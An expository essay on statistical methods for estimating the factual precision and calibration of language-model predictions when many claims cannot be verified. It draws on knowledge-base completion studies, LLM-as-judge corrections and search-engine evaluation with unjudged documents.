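*Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts a hidden word in a sentence, could fill gaps in Wikidata. Evaluators still have to decide how to score predictions like BERT's, although the model itself is now only of historical interest.

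For each of seven relations, the researchers sampled 10,000 subjects for which Wikidata had no value, such as people with no native language listed. They kept only BERT's more confident predictions and drew 50 per relation, 350 in all. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked up each prediction on the web. They labelled it true, plausible, unknown, implausible or false, and gave a link and a quotation to support the label. Anyone who chose "unknown" had to explain why.

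Veseli and colleagues calculated accuracy by counting true and plausible predictions as true and all others as false. The table gives the published shares and their accuracy figure, followed by two recalculated columns in which only "true" and "false" count as decided, because the researchers describe those two labels as "with evidence". Strict precision is the same as the "True" column.

| Relation | True | Plausible | Unknown | Implausible | False | Published accuracy | Decided-only | Bounds |
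|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 48% | 34% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 82% | 92% | 48% to 96% |
| Spoken language | 46% | 36% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 82% | 88% | 46% to 94% |
| Headquarters | 34% | 48% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 82% | 89% | 34% to 96% |
| Developer | 50% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 62% | 57% | 50% to 62% |
| Manufacturer | 20% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 72% | 22% | 22% | 20% to 28% |
| Language of film | 56% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 22% | 76% | 72% | 56% to 78% |
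| Citizenship | 52% | 38% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 90% | 90% | 52% to 94% |

For native language, the evidence settled only 26 of the 50 predictions, 24 as true and two as false. Strict precision is 24/50, or 48%, decided-only precision is 24/26, or 92%, and the bounds run from 48% to 96%. These bounds are consistent with the published 82%, but also with other values, such as 60%. The 82% is correct if all 17 plausible predictions are true and the seven unknown or implausible ones are false, or if as many of the 17 are false as of the seven are true.

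For manufacturers (the relation "producedBy"), the choice of formula hardly matters. The evidence was enough to label 46 of the 50 predictions true or false, so the bounds are only eight points apart. Somebody has usually written down who makes a product, but few pages state a person's native language. The researchers give the example of Marcus Adams, whose Wikipedia page never says that his native language is English.

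English is probably Adams's native language, and the real precision for this relation is probably well above 48%. But the researchers think BERT learned the link between people's names and their languages, so counting plausible predictions as true gives it credit for guessing.

The choice of formula also changes how the relations rank. Language of film is fifth by published accuracy but first by strict precision. Headquarters ties for second by published accuracy, at 82%, but is sixth by strict precision, at 34%. The only firm conclusion the bounds allow about the order in this sample is that manufacturers come last, because their upper bound of 28% is below every other relation's lower bound.

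The researchers used these accuracies to estimate how many facts BERT could add to Wikidata. About 7.87 million people had no native language listed, and BERT made a confident enough prediction for 86% of them, or 6.77 million. Multiplying by the 82% accuracy gives 5.55 million new facts, about 21 times as many as Wikidata already had for this relation. The estimate is about 3.25 million with strict precision and 6.50 million with the upper bound. For manufacturers, the published estimate is 55 new facts, and the bounds give 50 to 70.

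The 5.55 million figure is meant to count the facts that Wikidata could gain without error if people checked each prediction first. A checker who required evidence would accept only about 3.25 million. The researchers note that Wikidata generally discourages statistical inferences, so the lower figure is the better estimate for this use, even if many of the plausible predictions are true.

*Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise later that year with OpenAI's GPT-3. Annotators judged 800 predictions from 16 relations on a similar five-point scale, and the researchers again counted the second label, now "likely", as true. Their main result is that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision. They report one accuracy per relation, combining "correct" and "likely", so readers cannot work out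 how much of the 90% is supported by evidence.

### Sampling error with 50 predictions

The bounds for native language describe 50 predictions, but the researchers applied their accuracy figure to 6.77 million. A different random sample of 50 would have given different shares. The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n items is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a precision of 48% measured on 50 predictions, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 34% to 62%. For the upper bound of 96%, the same formula gives an interval from 91% to 101%, but precision cannot exceed 100%.

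*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this interval for samples smaller than a few hundred. The interval depends on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. If a model gets every item right, the interval shrinks to a single point, as though there were no uncertainty. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

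For native language, the Wilson interval is 35% to 61% for the lower bound on precision and 87% to 99% for the upper bound. The evaluator can allow for both unknown labels and sampling error by taking the lowest and highest of these figures, which gives a range of 35% to 99%. For manufacturers, the same method gives 11% to 42%.

Labelling more predictions would narrow the range for manufacturers, but the range for native language would stay wide without better evidence. If the researchers had labelled 5,000 predictions per relation and found the same shares, the range would shrink to about 19% to 29% for manufacturers but would still be about 47% to 97% for native language.

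These formulas also assume that predictions are independent, but claims from the same article are not. If a model confuses two people with the same name, ten claims can be wrong for the same reason, so a precision estimate based on 100 claims from ten articles is less certain than one based on 100 claims from 100 articles. A common remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results within each group are. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it were also unreliable in small samples, and they prefer Bayesian methods for grouped data.

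### Why 94% agreement does not justify the merge

Veseli and colleagues also labelled the 350 predictions themselves. Their labels matched the Mechanical Turk workers' labels for 69% of predictions on the five-value scale, and for 94% after they merged the labels into true and false.

The increase in agreement does not by itself support the merge, because merging labels can only turn disagreements into agreements. Merging all five labels into one would have produced 100% agreement.

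The merged labels seem more reliable, even after correcting for chance. Assuming both groups used the labels in the published proportions, merging raises kappa from about 0.55 to about 0.85. People can evidently tell whether a prediction looks right, but that does not mean they know whether it is right. For example, two annotators may both call "English" plausible for Marcus Adams because of his name, but their agreement is not evidence of what language he grew up speaking.

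The lower figure is also a problem for strict precision. For about a quarter of the predictions, the two groups chose different labels that the merge then combined. Most of these disagreements were probably between "true" and "plausible", since those two labels make up 71% of the total, and strict precision depends on that distinction. The 48% for native language might have been several points higher or lower if the annotators had been more or less willing to accept indirect evidence.

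### Averaging by claim or by article

When a model writes several articles, such as a long one about a capital city and a short one about an obscure village, the evaluator can pool all the claims and calculate one precision, or calculate a precision for each article and average the results.

| | True | False | Unknown | Strict precision | Decided-only precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 16 | 4 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
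| Village | 1 | 0 | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| Averaged by claim | 17 | 4 | 4 | 68% | 81% |
| Averaged by article | | | | 50% | 90% |

Averaging by article lowers strict precision by 18 points and raises decided-only precision by nine. The village article scores low on strict precision because most of its claims are unknown. Its decided-only precision is 100% because its only decided claim is true, and averaging by article gives that one claim as much weight as all 20 claims about the city.

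Averaging by claim measures how likely a randomly chosen claim is to be right, while averaging by article measures how reliable a typical article is, which may matter more to someone who reads only one. For decided-only precision, averaging by claim is safer when many articles have only one or two decided claims. Saeed and Razniewski average by article, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues similarly average by response, leaving out refusals.

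The way we average precision can change which model comes first. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the original Llama model's biographies have an average precision of 35.1%, compared with 33.8% for the version trained with FLAME. If we instead divide the average number of supported claims by the average number of all claims, the original model has 43.5% and the FLAME version has 45.1% (10.6 supported claims out of 23.5). The researchers found no significant difference in their own measure, so neither ranking is good evidence that one model is better.

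Answers with no claims need their own rule because their precision is 0/0. The same researchers count it as zero. This greatly lowers the score of a version of Llama that was trained with a method called FAITH and tended to answer in a single word. On 248 instructions that asked for facts, its precision was 10.1% with the answers that had no claims included and 78.1% without them. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that only about 32 of the 248 answers contained any claims. Neither percentage describes the model well unless the evaluator also reports how many answers contained claims.

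The same problem arises when an evaluator combines relations. Veseli and colleagues report 90% precision for GPT-3, weighting each relation by the number of facts it would add. The simple average of the accuracies for their 16 relations is 74%. Two thirds of the 27 million facts belong to one relation, the language in which a work is written, where accuracy was 92%. The weighted figure is right for somebody who wants to add all 27 million facts, but it is a poor guide to GPT-3's accuracy on a typical relation. Accuracy was only 24% for owners and 14% for capitals.

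### Counting an unknown prediction as half an error

The hallucination score of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues is a compromise between strict and decided-only precision:

(unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(all verifiable statements).

In this scheme, "unsupported" is close to "refuted". The weight of 0.5 comes from the recheck described earlier, in which 43% of the undecidable statements were not factual.

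If the formula divided by the number of statements instead of its square root, it would give an estimated error rate. In the example with 60 true, 5 false and 35 unknown predictions, that rate would be (5 + 17.5)/100, or 22.5%. The corresponding precision, 77.5%, is the midpoint of the bounds. Giving unknown predictions half the weight of false ones is therefore the same as assuming that half of them are true.

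With the square root, the same example scores 22.5/10, or 2.25. An answer four times as long with the same shares of each label would score 90/20, or 4.5, which is twice as high even though the answer is no less accurate. The score is therefore not a percentage. The researchers chose the square root so that errors in long answers would still affect the score. That makes sense for its original purpose of finding prompts that lead models to make many errors, but it is less suitable for comparing models that write answers of different lengths.

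Using the same weight for every model is also imprecise. In the recheck, 32% of GPT-4o's undecidable statements were not factual, compared with 49% for the larger Llama model. A weight of 0.5 is about right for the Llama model, but it counts more errors for GPT-4o than the annotators found.

Counting each undecidable statement as half an error can change a close ranking. On prompts of moderate difficulty, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had higher strict precision than the 405-billion-parameter one, 75.8% to 75.1%. But the larger model had a lower (better) hallucination score, 0.70 to 0.71, because more of its statements were undecidable and fewer were unsupported.

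## Checking a sample of the unknown predictions

Better evidence about the unknown predictions narrows the bounds on precision, but collecting it for all of them usually takes too much work. An evaluator can instead investigate a random sample thoroughly. A wider search may find a page that the first one missed, and a specialist source, such as a herbarium's staff register, may show where Elena Marsh worked. A domain expert may know of records that no search engine covers. Some claims will become checkable later, such as one about a company's revenue for a quarter it hasn't reported yet.

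### Seventy rechecked predictions

Let q̂ be the share of true predictions in the sample. The unknown predictions as a whole should be true about as often as the sampled ones, so the estimated precision is

P̂ = T/N + (U/N) × q̂.

With n predictions in the sample, the standard error is

(U/N) × √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n).

Small samples are useful because any error in q̂ is multiplied by U/N when calculating the precision. If 35% of the predictions are unknown, an error of ten percentage points in q̂ changes the estimated precision by only 3.5 points.

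Suppose a judge labels 1,000 predictions and finds 600 true, 50 false and 350 unknown. Experts recheck a random 70 of the unknown ones and find 42 true, 14 false and 14 still unknown. If the last 14 are all false, q̂, the estimated share of unknown predictions that are true, is 42/70, or 60%, and precision is 60% + 0.35 × 60% = 81%. If they are all true, q̂ is 80% and precision is 88%. The recheck narrows the bounds on precision from 60–95% to 81–88%.

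The standard error is about two points at each end, so a 95% interval that allows for both sampling error and the remaining unknowns runs from 77% to 91%. Decided-only precision, at 600/650 or 92%, is above this whole interval because it counts only the predictions the judge settled in the first round. Of the 56 predictions the experts could settle, 75% were true.

The standard error depends slightly on which predictions the evaluator wants to describe. For these 1,000 predictions alone, it falls from 2.0 to 1.8 points at the lower end, because the experts have checked a fifth of the unknowns. If the 1,000 are a sample of everything the model wrote, it rises to 2.2.

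### Which predictions to recheck

Rechecking the easy cases first can bias the precision estimate. Suppose 150 of the 350 unknown predictions are about well-known subjects and 90% of them are true, while the other 200 are about obscure subjects and 40% are true. Then 215 of the unknown predictions are true, and the real precision is 81.5%. An evaluator who rechecks 70 predictions about well-known subjects will find about 63 true and estimate a precision of 91.5%. The formula gives a standard error of just over one percentage point, but the estimate is ten points too high. The estimate is also close to the decided-only figure, so it would look like independent confirmation of that figure.

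Experts can bias a random sample by replacing hard cases with easier ones. A case they can't settle should stay in the sample, labelled unknown.

The evaluator can make the sample more efficient by dividing the unknown predictions into groups, by topic or popularity for example, and drawing a random sample from each. This is called stratified sampling. Each group's result counts in proportion to the group's size:

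q̂ = Σ (U_g/U) × q̂_g,

where U_g is the number of unknown predictions in group g and q̂_g is the share of true ones in its sample. With 30 checks on well-known subjects and 40 on obscure ones, the standard error of the precision falls from 2.0 to 1.8 points. A simple random sample would need about 94 checks to do as well. The evaluator also learns that the model is much less reliable on obscure subjects, which a single figure would hide.

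### Correcting the judge's own errors

The calculation so far treats the judge's 600 true and 50 false labels as correct. If 5% of the 600 predictions labelled true were false, precision would fall by three percentage points, which is more than the standard error, so the evaluator also has to recheck some of the predictions labelled true or false.

A correction from epidemiology, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, also works for judges with two labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models. Let θ be the real share of supported predictions and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share a of the supported predictions (its sensitivity) and rejects a share b of the others (its specificity). Then p = aθ + (1 − b)(1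 − θ), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (p + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

For Qwen3 8B, the judge from the earlier experiment on scientific claims, a is 62.9% and b is 96.9% when refuted and unknown both count as rejected. If the judge accepts 45% of a new model's predictions, the corrected figure is 0.419/0.598, or 70%.

Uncorrected scores can also be too high. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Its scores are too high for models with a real accuracy below 75% and too low for models above that. It also shrinks a real difference of ten points between models to six.

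For three labels, the evaluator replaces a and b with a matrix M. Each column shows how the judge labels predictions of one real kind, where "really unknown" means that careful people with the same evidence would also call the prediction unknown. For Qwen3, M is:

| Judge's label | Really supported | Really refuted | Really unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 62.9% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Refuted | 3.4% | 79.6% | 0.7% |
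| Unknown | 33.7% | 19.1% | 95.9% |

The reported shares equal M times the real shares, so the evaluator corrects them by multiplying by the inverse of M. If Qwen3 labels 45.1% of predictions supported, 3.4% refuted and 51.6% unknown, the corrected shares are about 70%, 1% and 29%. To find out how many of the unknown predictions are true, the evaluator still needs to recheck them with better evidence.

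### Combining many automatic labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, corrects the judge's overall acceptance rate without using the judge's error rates. The judge labels every prediction, and people label a random sample. The evaluator subtracts the judge's acceptance rate in that sample from the human rate and adds the difference to the judge's overall rate. For example, if the judge accepts 45% of all predictions, and people accept 71% of a sample in which the judge accepts 46%, the difference is 25 points and the estimate is 70%.

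A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the result is almost the same as the estimate from the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each method and proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these standard errors for a model with 10,000 predictions, 70% of them supported, when Qwen3 labels them all and people label a random 200:

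| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 280 human labels, so this judge's 10,000 automatic labels add as much precision as about 80 more human labels would.

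Better judges help more, but the accuracy required is high. Lee and colleagues derived a condition that a judge must meet before Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally good at accepting and rejecting must be right more than about 85% of the time, and even at 90%, the method wins only when the real score is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also used about 55,000 votes between pairs of answers, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of them. Judges may do better on factual claims, which leave less room for taste.

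PPI++ also makes it safe to use the label "plausible". A judge can mark each of the 350 unknown predictions as plausible or not, while experts check 70 of them. The marks only reduce the sampling error, to the extent that they match what the experts find.

### Where the corrections fail

Refuted predictions are often too rare for the matrix correction to estimate their share reliably. Qwen3 labelled 29 of 858 supported claims as refuted, a rate of 3.4%, but the true rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. That alone makes the corrected refuted share of 1% uncertain by about one point in each direction, and the correction can return a negative share. Labelling more claims at random helps slowly, since a sample of 200 would contain only about two refuted claims. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before applying the correction, but merging refuted with unknown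 would hide the clearest errors.

The judge's error rates can also change from one model to another. Measuring them once and reusing them with Rogan–Gladen requires less human labelling than prediction-powered inference, which needs labels for each model. The models can differ in accuracy, as long as the judge's error rate on correct answers is the same for every model, and so is its error rate on wrong answers.

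Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, an exam with an answer key. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Based on raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates made the estimate much worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49 points).

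The formula's denominator, a + b − 1, explains the failure. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and the smaller it is, the more it magnifies any mistake in the error rates. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval excluded the real difference.

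Fiedler recommends publishing this denominator for each model, with an interval. A large difference between models is a sign that a shared correction can distort the comparison, but a small difference doesn't rule this out. On mathematics questions, the difference was within the noise, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

How people choose the sample matters too. Chen and colleagues assume that the human-checked items are a random subset. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies these methods to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. An evaluator who finds an error and then checks similar claims breaks that assumption, though some recent extensions of the methods allow this kind of sampling.

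Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth, but people can't always decide. Niwa and colleagues report that annotators labelled 140 of 483 claims unknown in the Japanese test set, counting only claims that directly answered the user's question. If human unknowns count as "not supported", all these methods estimate strict precision, however good the judge is. The evaluator should run the correction once with the human unknowns counted as false and once with them counted as true, and report both results.

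### Unjudged documents in search engines

Researchers who test search engines have faced the same problem for decades. TREC, a long-running series of search competitions, uses collections that average about 800,000 documents. For each topic, assessors read only a pool of 1,000 to 2,000 documents that the competing systems ranked highly. The usual measures count every document outside the pool as irrelevant, just as strict precision counts unknown predictions as false. This can penalise a new system that finds relevant documents the assessors did not read.

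Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. For a topic with R documents judged relevant,

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n_r/R),

where the sum runs over the relevant documents the system found, and n_r is how many of the first R documents judged irrelevant it ranked above document r. Suppose R is 2 and a system returns a relevant document, an unjudged one, an irrelevant one and the other relevant one. The two relevant documents contribute 1 and 1/2, so bpref is 0.75. The unjudged document has no effect.

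To test bpref, Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random and compared the new rankings of systems with the original rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Bpref's tau stayed above 0.9 until only 25% of the judgments were left in one collection, and until 50% were left in the noisiest collection. The usual measures mostly deteriorated sooner.

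Like decided-only precision, bpref depends on which items have labels. Buckley and Voorhees point out that bpref is valid if relevant and irrelevant documents at a given rank are equally likely to have been judged, and that an unusual new system might violate this condition. They deleted judgments at random, so their experiments couldn't test that case. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) studied pools biased against some systems. They automatically reconstructed an unbiased set of judgments from the biased one, which gave more accurate evaluations than bpref.

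Inferred average precision is closer to the two-stage estimate. Ordinary average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document and averages the results. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, estimate it when assessors have judged only a random sample of the pool. For a relevant document at rank k, the estimated precision is

1/k + (d/k) × r/(r + s),

where d is the number of pool documents ranked above it, and r and s are how many of those the assessors judged relevant and irrelevant. The sample thus stands in for the unjudged documents in the pool, while documents outside the pool still count as irrelevant.

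With 5% of the judgments on one TREC collection, inferred average precision had a typical error of 0.046, compared with 0.197 for bpref. This comparison favours inferred average precision, because bpref was not designed to estimate average precision. The gap was much smaller for ranking the systems, with a tau of 0.84 for inferred average precision and 0.81 for bpref. A random sample therefore helps most when the evaluator needs the score itself rather than just the ranking.

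More recent studies have used language models to judge the missing documents. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, deleted relevant documents at random until 10% of the judgments were left, then had models fill the gaps. The average tau was 0.87 with Vicuna-7B and 0.92 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Abbasiantaeb (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, found that mixing human and automatic judgments could strongly favour or penalise new systems, and that the effect grew with the number of gaps. The results may differ because random deletion spreads the gaps across systems, but in practice they fall mostly on new ones.

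Abbasiantaeb recommends having the model label the whole pool instead of only the documents without human labels. For factual claims, this means running the same judge on every prediction by every model and using human labels to correct it. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) uses the average number of unjudged documents among a system's top results. Evaluators of factual claims could similarly use the share of each model's predictions that are labelled unknown.

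### How many predictions to check

Evaluators rarely justify their sample sizes, according to Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. For the two-stage estimate, the number of checks needed for a standard error of s is

n = (U/N)² × q(1 − q)/s².

An evaluator who has no estimate of q can use 0.5, which gives the largest n. If 35% of predictions are unknown, a standard error of two percentage points requires 77 checks, and a standard error of one point requires 306. If there are only 350 unknown predictions, 163 checks are enough for one point because the sample covers nearly half of them.

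Checking more predictions reduces only the sampling error, so it can be better to spend the money on checking fewer predictions more thoroughly. At $7.50 each, rechecking all 350 unknown predictions costs $2,625. If half of them remain unknown, the range between the bounds is 17.5 points wide. The same money covers 70 checks at $37.50 each. If only a fifth of those predictions remain unknown, as in the worked example, the range is 14 points wide, including sampling error. A pilot of 20 or 30 predictions can show how many each kind of check can label true or false.

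Checks also take more time or money in some groups than in others. The most efficient number of checks in a group is proportional to the group's size times √(q(1 − q)/c), where c is the time or money one check takes. If checks on obscure subjects take four times as much, the evaluator should make half as many of them as if all checks took the same amount.

Checking several predictions about one subject together saves time, because the expert finds and reads the sources only once. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this saving to estimate the accuracy of large databases of triples. The method draws subjects with a probability proportional to their number of triples, then checks at most a few triples for each. Combined with stratified sampling, such designs cut checking time by up to 60%.

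The saving depends on the margin of error as well as the time per check. Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, checked automatic links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. They grouped links by term and kept sampling until the margin of error fell below five points, which meant checking 2,749 of the 11,184 links. The estimated accuracy was 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Checking a link took 13 seconds if it followed another from the same group and 25 seconds otherwise, so they estimate grouping saved 29% of the experts' time.

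That estimate compares equal numbers of links. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of about 120 links would have given a margin of error of five points at this accuracy and taken about 50 minutes instead of 13 hours. Links in the same group are not independent, just as claims from the same article are not, so each extra link adds less information. But even treating each of the 1,044 groups as a single observation would give a margin under two points, so the published interval may be too cautious. An evaluator should compare designs by the time each needs to reach the same margin.

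Sometimes the evaluator only has to decide whether a model passes a threshold, such as 80% precision. For this, Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection that accepts or rejects a batch according to the number of errors in a sample. They found that it can halve the number of checks needed for the same statistical guarantees.

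## Finding predictions that are confidently wrong

Two models with the same precision can differ in how confident they are when they are wrong. If a model's errors are mostly low-confidence, a user can avoid many of them by ignoring uncertain answers, but this filter won't remove errors made with high confidence.

A prediction is confidently wrong if the evidence refutes it and the model's confidence in it was above a stated threshold, such as 90%. Suppose a model predicts with 96% confidence that Elena Marsh, the fictional botanist, was born in York, and with the same confidence that she had a son called Daniel. Her database entry gives Leeds as her birthplace and doesn't mention Daniel. The first prediction is confidently wrong, but the second is confident and unknown, so it should be counted separately.

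Someone should recheck each prediction that appears confidently wrong. When real errors are rare, a judge's mistaken refutations can outnumber its correct ones, as in the calculation for Qwen3 8B.

### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. For a claim of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, a common measure of confidence is the geometric mean,

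exp((1/n) × Σ log pₜ).

This measures confidence in the wording as well as the fact. A model may put nearly all its probability on Leeds but split it between "was born in Leeds" and "came from Leeds".

An evaluator can also ask the model how sure it is, even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal token probabilities. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) had such models choose from 14 levels of decisiveness, then converted each level to a number between 0 and 1.

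A third measure of confidence is agreement, the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that support a claim. If the evaluator asks for five biographies of a person and three support the claim, the model's confidence in the claim is 60%. This measure applies the closed-world assumption to the model's own answers, because a biography that omits the claim lowers the score as much as one that contradicts it. A true but minor detail that appears in only one of the five biographies therefore scores 20%.

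The last measure, the absence of words such as "probably", is the weakest because it depends so much on style. *LLMpedia*'s articles, for example, state nearly everything as fact because encyclopedias do. Adding hedges afterwards requires knowing where they belong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) ranked answers by token probability, by stated confidence and by the probability the model gave to its answer being true, then reworded the least confident answers to express doubt. This worked no better than hedging every answer, which suggests that the rankings didn't pick out the right answers to hedge.

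*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) compared several confidence measures on long answers by their AUROC, the probability that a random correct claim gets a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over five open models, AUROC on biographies was 0.62 for token probability and 0.85 for agreement. On a wider range of topics, the figures were 0.55 and 0.73.

Agreement between a model's answers doesn't expose a mistake that the model repeats. Llama 3.3 70B wrote five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, and three of them called him an Irish architect. One of the three also included a made-up firm, a made-up tower and two made-up awards. When Fan and colleagues asked for his profession in separate sessions, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. None of these answers was correct, but their disagreement revealed the model's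 uncertainty. Fan and colleagues' method lowers a claim's confidence when separate answers contradict it, which raised the average AUROC on biographies from 0.83 to 0.86 across six models.

### Calibration when some labels are unknown

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of its predictions at 90% confidence are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The evaluator groups predictions by confidence and calculates

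ECE = Σ (n_g/n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of predictions in group g, n is the total, and the last two terms are the group's share of true predictions and its average confidence.

The formula needs an accuracy for each group, but unknown labels allow only a range. Suppose a model makes 200 predictions in two groups:

| | Confidence of 90% or more | Confidence of 60% to 70% |
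|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 93% | 65% |
| True / false / unknown | 70 / 5 / 25 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Accuracy with unknowns left out | 93% | 67% |
| Accuracy with unknowns counted as false | 70% | 40% |
| Possible accuracy | 70% to 95% | 40% to 80% |

In the first group, the confident error rate is 5% if all the unknown predictions are true and 30% if they are all false. The model could therefore be underconfident by two percentage points or overconfident by 23.

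For both groups together, ECE is about one point if we leave out the unknowns and 24 points if we count them as false. The model can therefore look almost perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on how we treat the unknowns. To bound ECE, we find the smallest and largest possible gaps between confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the smallest gaps for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. Here, ECE is between 0 and 24 points.

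Rechecking the confident unknowns narrows this range quickly. If 15 of the 25 turn out to be true and 10 false, accuracy in the first group is 85% and the confident error rate is 15%. Evaluators who recheck a sample of unknown predictions should therefore treat the confident ones as a separate group.

Even with complete labels, a low ECE doesn't mean that confidence helps to find errors. Liu and Wang point out that a model can get a low ECE by always predicting its average accuracy. If 70% of its claims are true and it gives every claim 70% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence cannot separate true claims from false ones. Abbasli and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on trivia questions show a milder version of this problem. Their method had a much lower ECE than a simple baseline (0.006 compared with 0.090), but also a lower AUROC (0.62 compared with 0.77).

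### Calibration under closed-world and open-world tests

Evaluators who can't measure calibration on unknown predictions may measure it on known facts and assume that it carries over. Two studies from 2020 tested this with knowledge-graph embedding models, which are small models that represent the entities and relations in a database as lists of numbers and use those numbers to score possible triples. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with the tests remains.

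In *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction*, Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020) tested how well four models predicted the relation between two entities. The main dataset had 272,192 triples and 773 relations. The closed-world test counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the held-out triple. They calibrated the models with vector scaling, which multiplies each relation's score by a learned weight and adds a learned constant before converting the scores to probabilities. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), which had been almost 80 percentage points for one model, to between 1.8 and 3.1 points.

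The open-world test used only predictions that were missing from the database and had a confidence of at least 80%. Five crowd workers judged each of 1,152 such triples using Wikidata and Wikipedia. After the same calibration, only 55% of the predictions were true, and ECE was between 23 and 34 points. Calibration still helped, since only about 30% of the confident predictions were true without it.

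Safavi and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. First, every question in the closed-world test has a known answer, but outside it two entities may have no further relation for the model to find. Second, the calibration step treated every missing triple as false, while the workers judged some of them true. Third, some relations require knowledge that the database doesn't contain. One model was 96% confident that the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto was the architect of a Mario video game.

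How the predictions were selected probably matters too. The researchers built the questions from triples in the database and discarded every prediction that the database already contained, which removed most of the correct answers. The average pair of entities in the dataset had 1.12 relations, so a second true relation was uncommon. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, so 900 are true. If the database contains 850 of these 900, the remaining 150 predictions include only 50 true ones, an accuracy of 33%. Measuring calibration only on predictions missing from a reference produces the same effect.

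The workers could also answer "unsure" if they found no information either way. The published results give only the share of true predictions, so readers can't tell how much of the overconfidence comes from errors and how much from missing evidence.

*Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2020) found that standard tests could even get the direction of miscalibration wrong. Databases contain only true triples, so researchers create false ones by swapping in other entities. Random swaps usually produce absurd triples that are easy to reject, while more careful swaps produce harder ones. The DistMult model looked better calibrated than RotatE with random swaps, but lost that advantage with other kinds. In general, these tests made the models look underconfident.

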